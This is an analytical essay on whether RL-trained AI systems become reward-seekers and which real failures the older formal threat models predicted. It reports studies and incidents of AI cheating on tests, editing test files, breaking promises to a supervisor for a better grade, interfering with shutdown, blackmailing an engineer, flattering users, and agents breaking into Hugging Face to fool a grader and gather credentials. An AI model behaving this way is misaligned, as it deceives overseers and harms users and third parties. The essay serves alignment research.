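A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on clever search, is that graders make mistakes. Whenever an automatic test passes a program that doesn't work, training rewards the appearance of success. A network that tracks what the grader checks will then do better than one that tracks the task, even if it has no access to a reward button. For coding agents, this seems to me the most serious problem with Turner's original argument, since their training includes huge numbers of imperfect tests.

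Others said that the basic point was old. In 2019 Drexler had devoted a section of a long report to the difference between reinforcement learning systems and reward-seeking agents, and an essay called *Utility ≠ Reward* had distinguished what a system is optimized by from what it optimizes for. Turner acknowledged both, but could also quote well-known textbooks and a widely read list of AI dangers that treated reward as what the agent is trying to get. Some of these passages were probably just loosely worded, but others were mistaken.

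### Language models have read about reward

In 2022 Turner thought that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward, so the updates could not strengthen them, and that by the time it understood its own training, it would already care about other things. That is plausible for a robot that starts with no prior training, but language models learn from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about graders, reward functions and AI systems that cheat.

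In 2025, Turner conceded that a system can have thoughts about reward from the start, which training can then reinforce, and he no longer endorses the part of his argument that assumed otherwise. He also worried that models might learn the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and act it out. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that both reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded, and interferes with the reward signal to get that reward.

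Many people thought that reward hacking by language models had already shown that trained systems pursue reward. Turner replied that they were confusing reward hacking with reward-seeking. A model that copies the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem is reward hacking, but it may have learned only a habit of making tests pass, without any regard for the reward. The confusion goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used "reward hacking" for both tricks like this and tampering with the reward itself.

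Turner pointed to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave them a chance to edit their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. But the experiment tested only whether models tamper with the reward function, and a system can also seek reward by giving the grader what it checks for.

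Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be pursuing reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think.

### Changing what a model expects its grader to like

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test a model's motives by changing what it believes the grader prefers. A model that writes good code to please the grader should follow the change, while one that writes good code because users want it shouldn't change much.

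The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because a capable model might suspect a test if a prompt simply described the grader's preferences. One copy of a model learned from the documents that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whether the grader's preferences or the users' have more influence.

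The experiment needs the two sides to have conflicting tastes. In early trials, when the researchers taught a model about only one party's taste, it tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law.

They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without any safety training. At each stage they trained 36 copies, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task. On average across these tasks, copies from later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The copies' preferences among the other three changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive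 to documents. The rise was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish its work without it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
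| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. The late model broke its promises about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents, so most of the effect came from the second, where it learned that keeping promises would score well and kept them. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

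Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests. At least in these models, reward hacking and reward-seeking, which are different things, increased together.

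Caution is warranted because the evidence of a trend comes from one training run, the tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may have side effects. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little of the right training, or it may lack the tendency. But Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to make their method work, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that training on the documents didn't have its intended effect.

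### When training favours reward-seeking

A rare behaviour gives training little to work with, and a behaviour that doesn't help gives training no reason to spread it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts both facts into one formula. It describes GRPO, an algorithm that makes a model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt relative to the others. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts do better than the group by an average of *Ā*, then each batch changes its weight by

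$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where κη is a constant for the training method. (This π is a frequency, not a policy.) With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in one attempt in ten gets ten times the push of one that appears in one in a hundred. The developers of Beam found that they could predict how behaviours would spread better from frequency and advantage together than from frequency alone. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the resulting pattern "rich-get-richer".

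Turner's argument was mostly about π, the probability that the model behaves a given way, while the critics' argument about selection was mostly about *Ā*, the average advantage that behavior earns in training. Pretraining raises π for reward-seeking because the model learns what a grader is, and faulty graders raise *Ā* by rewarding attention to the grader.

Training on more varied tasks may also favor reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 batches. With one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit specific to that task. If the batches are split evenly among a hundred kinds of task, only ten can reinforce each task-specific habit, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a habit that helps on every task, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, expresses this as a scaling law. If reward-seeking starts out rarer by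 some factor, increasing the number of environments by a corresponding factor can make up for it.

That result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The toy model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and ignores any skills they share. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic is useful everywhere too, but isn't considered reward-seeking. A general habit of working out what the user meant would also carry over, and would do nearly as well as reward-seeking if graders were accurate.

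On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This is a prediction about training pressure, so whether a given model becomes a reward-seeker still depends on its starting point and on which other strategies would score well.

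Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training can favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also influence which motives arise. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer conflicts with following instructions. An aligned motive may then lead to nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking one.

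### How much of each view remains

Turner was right that reward maximization does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. The coin agent shows this, since its reward function was correct but it learned to run to the right instead of pursuing the coin. We can therefore apply a theorem about optimal policies to a trained system only if we can explain why training would produce a nearly optimal policy.

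The forecast that trained systems would seldom care much about reward has held up less well. By late training, o3's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader. This doesn't contradict Turner's prediction that models wouldn't tamper with their reward signal, which Højmark and colleagues did not test. But a model that breaks promises when doing so earns a better grade is dangerous even if it never tampers with the signal.

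The newer results also fit shard theory in one respect. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, which is how a shard would behave. In 2025 Turner accepted that training could reinforce shards that seek reward. Defenders of the older picture can still argue, as Soares did, that a more capable system will eventually turn its scattered motives into one consistent goal. No experiment described here tests that, because none followed a system while it rewrote its own values.

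## Which failures of real systems did the models foresee?

By late 2026, working AI systems had produced enough evidence to check the old warnings. A warning that AI may do something harmful and unexpected comes true almost whatever happens, so a failure counts as foreseen here only if someone described its mechanism in writing before it occurred.

For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. This passes the test because it gives a cause (the reward depends on what the robot sees, not on how clean the room is) and a specific result. The same paper's definition of an accident would fail the test because it covers any harmful and unexpected behaviour.

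### Cheating on ordinary tasks

AI agents now regularly cheat to complete their tasks. In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often each one cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

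The formal models explain why agents might cheat, but not why the rates differ so much. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, but it does not predict whether an agent will cheat in one run out of 125 or in five out of eight. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop adds that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected the variation came from differences in training and alignment techniques.

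Unclear instructions only partly explain why models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a tougher prompt made four models cheat more often.

The table applies the test to cheating and six other failures. The dates show when someone described each mechanism, often years before anyone proved a theorem about it.

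| Failure | Model behind the prediction | Date of prediction | Observed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating to score well | MDP whose reward differs from the designers' aim | 2016 | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs in Gray Swan's tests |
| Interfering with one's own evaluation | AIXI-like agents that can alter their inputs; MDPs in which a physical device computes the reward | 2011 and 2016 | About 700 OpenAI agents in July 2026 |
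| Resisting shutdown | Expected utility maximizer | 2008 | Some models in tests from 2025, depending heavily on the instructions |
| Flattering users | Agent trained on human approval | 2022 | A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 |
| Encouraging users' delusions | None in this form | – | Allegations in lawsuits from 2025 |
| Narrow bad training that changes a model's whole character | None | – | About 20% of answers to selected questions, up from 0% |
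| Behaviour that depends on an assumed persona | None of the formal models, though an essay on language models described it | 2022 | Claude misbehaved more in tests under other names |

### The agents that went after their grader

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to learn how to fool the program that would grade them. Fifteen years earlier, Ring and Orseau had described agents that interfere with their own inputs. Amodei and colleagues had also warned that an agent might tamper with the device that computes its reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates the company's explanation with a decade-old boat-racing game much like the one in the gridworlds.

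In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They report that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 66 in getting credentials or infrastructure that might be useful later. The interest in credentials and infrastructure resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In 2022, *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, had listed the lack of evidence for power-seeking in trained systems as a weakness of one such account. The July evidence is still rough, because an AI model labelled the motives and the investigators had no time to check its labels closely.

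Other parts of the incident fit the formal models less well. An evaluation tests agents without training them, so these agents had no reward to gain in the MDP sense. They pursued a score because of something they had learned earlier. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's grader checked only for the right answer, which most of the agents already had. The agents believed that it would also check how they had found the answer. An agent that maximizes expected reward can make this mistake if its beliefs are wrong, so the wasted effort doesn't count against the theory.

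The agents' generosity is harder to explain. Of the 100 agents, 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempt because the results might help others. In several cases the agent thought its attempt was already worthless, so it was giving up little. But agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. An agent that maximizes its own reward has no reason to do this. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so a theory of cooperation between similar agents, such as Meulemans and colleagues' from 2025, might explain it. But the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is mostly about helping peers.

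OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent objected that an action was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar influence in experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, which an agent that only wanted a high score would have little reason to do.

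Researchers who worried about deceptive AI expected it to hide its misbehaviour from people. The July agents worked hard to mislead the automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans. That may not be typical, since METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

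### Shutdown: the right prediction for the wrong reason?

Omohundro's 2008 paper gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown that would have prevented them from finishing a task. The theory appears to have predicted this behavior.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* then examined why this happened, using a version of the test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions to allow the shutdown. The model complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the others, its reasoning was about finishing or saving its work, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the researchers added to the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there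 when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the clearer instructions.

The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. A commenter objected that this was still instrumental convergence, because the model avoided shutdown in order to complete its task. The commenter added that the results with clear instructions might only show that, for now, obedience outweighs this reasoning. The reply was that the model had inferred what one particular task required, which is much less than a general tendency to preserve itself.

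The commenter has a good point about the theory. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, survival is a means to an end, so an agent with nothing left to do has no reason to resist shutdown. The researchers also tested this by asking for the shutdown only after the models had finished their work, and all three models complied every time. The results support this argument, but not the stronger view that people drew from the power-seeking theorems, that a capable system has some goal of its own beyond the present task and so resists shutdown in general.

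The two explanations suggest different remedies. A sentence in the prompt may be enough if a model resists shutdown because it misunderstood its priorities, but a model with goals of its own may find a way around that sentence. Palisade's attempts at clearer wording reduced resistance without eliminating it. The DeepMind team found that wording less effective than its own, but doesn't claim that its instructions would work everywhere.

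Fortune (2026) reports that in later tests, a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, but found models that acted to protect other models from shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task has no obvious reason to protect another agent.

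### Flattery and delusions

Theorists foresaw flattery, although it is usually thought of as a problem they missed. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes an argument by Richard Ngo that a model trained on human approval might withhold information or play down evidence of its mistakes. Ngo also expected training to favour tricks that work on many tasks, such as sounding persuasive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. This is reward hacking with the user's approval as the proxy. Developers have not eliminated flattery, which is usually called sycophancy. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's test of it, where 0% is ideal.

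Theorists only partly foresaw harm to vulnerable users. In November 2025, users and bereaved families brought seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide or harmful delusions. Theorists had considered machines that change people's desires, but they imagined an agent that does this because it gains from the change. A chatbot can strengthen a delusion just by agreeing with one message after another, even if it gains nothing from doing so.

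The standard models also make this kind of harm easy to overlook. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot cannot make the human's judgment worse. The mathematics would allow a modeller to add a state for the user's grip on reality and let it change during a conversation, so the models could have represented the danger if someone had thought to look for it.

### Bad code and a bad character

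In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training did not have this effect in a control experiment where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

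An MDP gives no reason to expect this. Changing the reward in one situation affects the best action in another only if the second can lead to the first. The cleaning robot's best action when its battery is low depends on the reward for cleaning when the battery is high, because recharging takes it from one to the other. A question about world history doesn't lead to a programming task, so new rewards for code shouldn't affect the answer. But a neural network uses the same weights for both, and an MDP doesn't include those weights.

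Goal misgeneralization comes closer. Insecure code fits both a narrow goal, writing bad code, and a broad one, harming the user, and the network might learn the broad one. This resembles the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. It also explains the control experiment, in which the code no longer suggests any wish to harm. However, nobody seems to have predicted this. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they found a list of possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising.

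### Names, reasons and stories

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown in a fictional scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and reached an explanation other than instrumental convergence, even though the behavior had looked like a clear case of it.

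The researchers concluded that accidental rewards in training were mostly not the cause of the misaligned behaviour, partly because misalignment kept falling during later reinforcement learning. The larger problem was that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model could take actions in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on how AIs behave in dramatic stories, which it had learned from its original training text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

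The 2022 essay *Simulators* anticipated that a model's persona would matter. It argued that language models imitate the characters and processes that could have produced a text. But it started from how language models learn to predict words and used none of the formal models of agents.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in situations much like those in the tests, but the average rate of misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They achieved a similar result with far less data by training Claude to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas, although in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself.

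They also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail or situations like the tests. Separately, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both identical alignment training. The models generalized from that training to different values.

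It is hard to see how a model based on reward could have predicted these results. In the first comparison, the assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but only one set included reasons. A reward function that scores only the action would rate the two sets equally, yet one worked much better. The stories are an even clearer case, because the model takes no action while it reads them, so there is nothing to reward.

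Reward-based theories do leave room for such effects. In the formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the push that training gives a behaviour depends on how often the behaviour already appears, and stories can change that frequency. But the formula takes the starting frequency as given, so it is as compatible with Li and colleagues' result as it would have been with the opposite one.

Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, describes a gap that helps explain the omission. Shah argues that a complete threat model needs both an account of how people build powerful AI and an account of how that AI then causes a catastrophe. The utility maximizer came with only the second. People knew how to build deep reinforcement learning systems and language models but had no good account of how they would become dangerous. Shah proposed that a network trained on many tasks might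 adapt skilfully to a change in the world but stop doing what its designers want. This proposal is a better guide to the failures of 2025 than the utility maximizer, though it doesn't mention personas or stories.

### Are the missed failures the minor ones?

Defenders of the formal models can accept all these omissions and say that they matter less than the failures the models did foresee. A chatbot that flatters people does limited damage, while an agent that breaks into other companies' computers to pass a test could do far more as its abilities grow. The early theorists were mostly trying to describe systems much more capable than any that existed in 2026, so evidence from today's systems can't show that they were wrong about more capable ones.

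OpenAI reports that the cheating it observes has grown more complex as its models have become more capable. The danger can rise even if the rate of cheating doesn't, because a more capable system can do more harm each time it cheats. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar worry about Gray Swan's results. But some of the most capable models had the lowest rates in those tests, so developers seem able to reduce the problem.

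Some of the failures that the theorists missed are serious. The lawsuits against OpenAI concern deaths. Everyday complaints also differ from the failures the theorists listed. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports. Of these, 43.4% involve overeagerness, meaning roughly that the agent did more than anyone asked, and only 6.0% involve reward hacking. (An AI sorted the reports, nobody has verified them, and users may not notice successful cheating.) The negative side effects that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 cover some of this overeagerness, but the robot in their example breaks a vase because the vase is in its way, not because the robot is trying to be extra helpful.

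A more serious problem with the reply is that the foreseen and unforeseen failures are connected. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which AI models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Reward hacking was foreseen, but reward-based formal models gave no reason to expect it to spread to the rest of an AI model's behaviour. Blackmail to avoid shutdown is similar. Omohundro's argument predicts it, but an engineer relying on that argument would have looked for a fault in Claude's goals or rewards, and would have had no reason to try giving Claude better stories about AI.

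## Did mathematical convenience cause the omissions?

Researchers who reasoned with reward-based models missed several failures that those models describe badly. We can blame the models only if we have some reason to think the same people would have noticed more with other models, or with none. A well-documented case of this kind in economics shows what good evidence would look like.

### How economists lost an idea

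In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined a poor country that moves 20,000 workers off the land and into a shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money by itself, because its workers would not spend all their wages on shoes. But if many industries built factories at once, each factory's workers would buy the others' goods, and all the factories could make a profit.

In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Paul Krugman explains why economists forgot this idea. The idea depends on economies of scale, meaning that a big factory makes each shoe more cheaply, and until the 1970s economists did not know how to include these in a formal model of a whole economy. In the 1940s they could still publish a persuasive argument in words, but after 1960 a critic would have asked for the model. When Krugman was a student in the 1970s, the idea seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless".

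Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny finally published a simple model in 1989. In a version with invented numbers, each industry has 100 workers, who each make one unit worth 1 by traditional methods and earn 1. A modern factory needs 40 workers to run at all, plus 0.4 of a worker for each unit, and must pay each worker 1.4. If one industry modernizes alone, it still sells only 100 units. It needs 80 workers, who cost 112, so it loses 12. If every industry modernizes, each employs all 100 of its workers for 140 and sells 150 units, for a profit of 10. So the country can stay poor even though no firm has made a mistake.

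The 1989 model takes up three pages, and as far as Krugman can see, someone could have written it in 1955.

Krugman also compares Rosenstein-Rodan's idea with Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour, which came from the same period. Krugman thinks Lewis's theory was less interesting and had weak evidence behind it. But it left out economies of scale, so theorists could model it with the tools they had, and they wrote a great many papers about it. To make an equally strong case about AI safety, we would want to find two risks that looked about equally serious, one much easier to model, and see that researchers dropped the one that was harder to model.

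### Rewards, habits and authority

Convenience can also influence research through career incentives. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that economics rewards "hard" research over "soft" research, so economists ignore important problems that are difficult to study with "hard" methods. In slides on the subject, Akerlof uses the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, apply the argument to research on the very long-term future, which they say economists avoid because most of it requires softer methods.

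Agre (1997) describes an influence that is harder to notice, his own assumptions. As a doctoral student in AI at MIT in the 1980s, he spent years failing to find an original topic. When he studied how a machine could learn a concept from examples, for instance, every approach led back to one mathematical structure that others had already worked out. He also could not learn much from philosophy or sociology, because he read every book as the description of a mechanism. He had to stop reading this way before he saw that his assumptions had made the answer look inevitable.

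Agre's colleagues were no easier to persuade. They used "planning" for a particular kind of program and also for any orderly behaviour, so when he suggested that people don't get through the day by carrying out plans, he seemed to be denying that people's behaviour had any order. They told him to build a program that worked better. He came to think this reasonable-sounding demand made real disagreement almost impossible, because others would describe any program he built in the old terms. His programs also kept some of the old assumptions. Pengi, which he and David Chapman built to play a video game, had a view of its world from above, like the reader of a diagram.

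This is one dissident's memoir, but it suggests why people may miss an omission even when nobody would punish them for pointing it out.

Historians have found similar habits outside AI. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson and five co-authors argue that American strategists and social scientists of the Cold War came to equate rationality with rules that a machine could follow, and left out judgment. Some described the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, the game our two robots play in the corridor. Alignment researchers inherited some tools from the same setting. Richard Bellman developed the backward calculation for MDPs at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force.

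A proof can also lead people to trust claims it doesn't cover. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes VIPER, a British microprocessor that its promoters presented as mathematically proved correct. A company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence over this claim, but went out of business before a court could decide what "proved" meant.

Alignment research has a mild parallel. One researcher told Turner that the power-seeking paper was a much better reference for machine learning researchers than Omohundro's essay, because it was formal and had appeared at a major conference. The paper was more persuasive, but its argument was narrower, because its theorems were about optimal policies while the essay was about AI systems in general.

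### Misleading names

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "understand" and "goal". A programmer who calls the main loop "understand" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince oneself that it understands something.

In 2024 Turner made the same complaint about alignment research, listing "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking" among the suspect words. "Discount rate" is a good example. In an MDP, the discount factor is part of what the agent maximizes. In neural network training, it only affects how much later rewards count in the updates, but the name suggests that the trained network will itself care less about the future at that rate.

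Turner believed that much of the case for AI accident risk rested on word games like this. Another alignment researcher agreed that the words mislead people but didn't think the case depends on them. He said that in one widely read account of how AI could take over, you could replace "reward" with "whatever training reinforced" and the argument would still stand.

A useful way to test arguments about reward is to replace the word with "the size of an update." The claim that a network will want reward because training maximizes it is then no longer persuasive, but the argument from faulty graders still holds because it doesn't depend on the word.

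In a 2019 paper about fair algorithms, Selbst and colleagues named a related problem the "formalism trap". No formula can settle what fairness requires, because people disagree about it and the answer depends on the situation and on who takes part in the decision. The gridworlds' hidden performance function carries a similar risk. Because it expresses what the designers wanted as a number, researchers can easily forget to ask whether anyone else should have had a say.

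In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe concluded that the vocabulary of the original 2016 paper captured a range of what goes wrong in real incidents, but that a fuller explanation must also include the people and organizations around the system. This is a real omission, but mathematics probably didn't cause it, since Amodei and colleagues defined an accident in plain English in the 2016 paper, as a departure from what the designers had in mind.

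### What researchers say about their choices

Some alignment researchers said openly that convenience influenced their choice of topics. Soares and Fallenstein made tractability a criterion for MIRI's topics, and Leike and colleagues left some subjects out of "AI Safety Gridworlds" because they were hard to specify on a grid. These statements are strong evidence about what people worked on, but weaker evidence about what they thought was dangerous.

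*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from doing research with human subjects. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Effects on careers and publications averaged about 1. A preference for existing data mattered more to technical researchers (1.7) than to those who study AI in its social setting (0.7).

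Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the researchers. One estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another could not run a study of people working with AI because it would have cost $300,000. Prestige did matter to some. A woman in a theoretical research group said she avoided human studies because colleagues would assume she was doing "woman" research.

Judging by the averages, cost influences these researchers more than the academic rewards that Akerlof describes. But people may not recognize how prestige affects them, and a 2026 survey about human subjects is only indirect evidence about why theorists used MDPs ten years earlier.

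Early alignment research didn't depend much on journals or promotion committees, which is another reason to doubt that Akerlof's explanation fits it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. That freed them from some academic pressures, but perhaps they also lost some of academia's strengths.

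Newcomers to a close-knit research community could pick up its founders' models along with their worries, whether or not the models were convenient. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community recruits people and spreads ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats the study's warning that a close network with its own jargon may become a monoculture.

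### Other explanations, and what the dates rule out

Perhaps people already believed that capable machines would seek power, and chose models that expressed this belief. Omohundro published his argument in 2008 and Bostrom his in 2012, both in ordinary prose. Turner and colleagues didn't publish the final version of their theorems until 2021, so the theorems can't have caused the worry.

The worry that advanced AI would seek power came before the theorems about power in MDPs, but researchers already had a formal model of such an AI. Omohundro thought of advanced AI as an expected utility maximizer, a model that economists had used since the 1940s, and Hutter had introduced AIXI in 2000. Researchers' beliefs about power may have led them to MDPs, but an older and equally convenient model helped to form those beliefs.

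The success of reinforcement learning is a good explanation for the choices researchers made in 2016 and 2017, just after AlphaGo, but not for AIXI or MIRI's 2014 agenda. If it is right, researchers should also have changed their methods when language models became the leading approach, and many did. Most of the evidence about the failures of 2025 and 2026 comes from experiments on trained networks, not from theorems. Researchers who cared mainly about proofs would have had less reason to switch. Still, experiments on language models had become cheap to run by then, so some researchers may have switched for convenience.

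Funders are a weaker explanation for the early models, because researchers had been using all of them for years by 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed the money that Ahmed and colleagues stress. Founders explain the models better, since MIRI selected its few researchers for mathematical skill, and mathematicians tend to look for problems they can state mathematically.

Agre's experience shows that such influences are hard to trace, even for the researcher himself. A foundation set up to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study and left him free to spend much of his time on phenomenology and literary theory. The paper on Pengi later became widely cited, and he thinks this was partly because the military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots. He could not tell whether changes in military thinking had already influenced the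 work as he was doing it.

If mathematical convenience was the main cause of the omissions, we would expect researchers to have studied the risks that were easy to model and neglected the ones that were hard to model.

| Risk | Difficulty of modelling it | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who cut corners in a race | Fairly easy | Armstrong and colleagues modelled it in 2013, though MIRI chose not to work on it |
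| Many agents whose interests partly conflict | Hard | Littman put it off in 1994, and alignment researchers seldom studied it |
| An agent that is part of its own world | Very hard | MIRI listed it as an unsolved problem in 2014 and kept working on it |
| A chatbot that worsens a user's judgment and gains nothing by it | Easy, with one added state | Theorists considered AI that changes people's desires, but only where the AI gains from it |

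The prediction does fairly well on races and on games with many players. It fails on embedded agency, which MIRI pursued because the standard models handled it badly. It also fails on the chatbot. That omission seems to have come from a prior belief that an AI does serious harm only when it has something to gain, although someone who describes every AI as a maximizer will naturally start by asking what it stands to gain.

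Researchers who used other methods did pay attention to this kind of harm. Bo and colleagues cite their frameworks from 2022 and 2023, which cover the harms people experience when they interact with AI. This is some evidence that methods affect what people notice. But these researchers also started with different concerns, and they could already watch the public using language models.

### Warnings as training data

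Language models learn from text that includes warnings about AI, so threat models may also shape the AI systems themselves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

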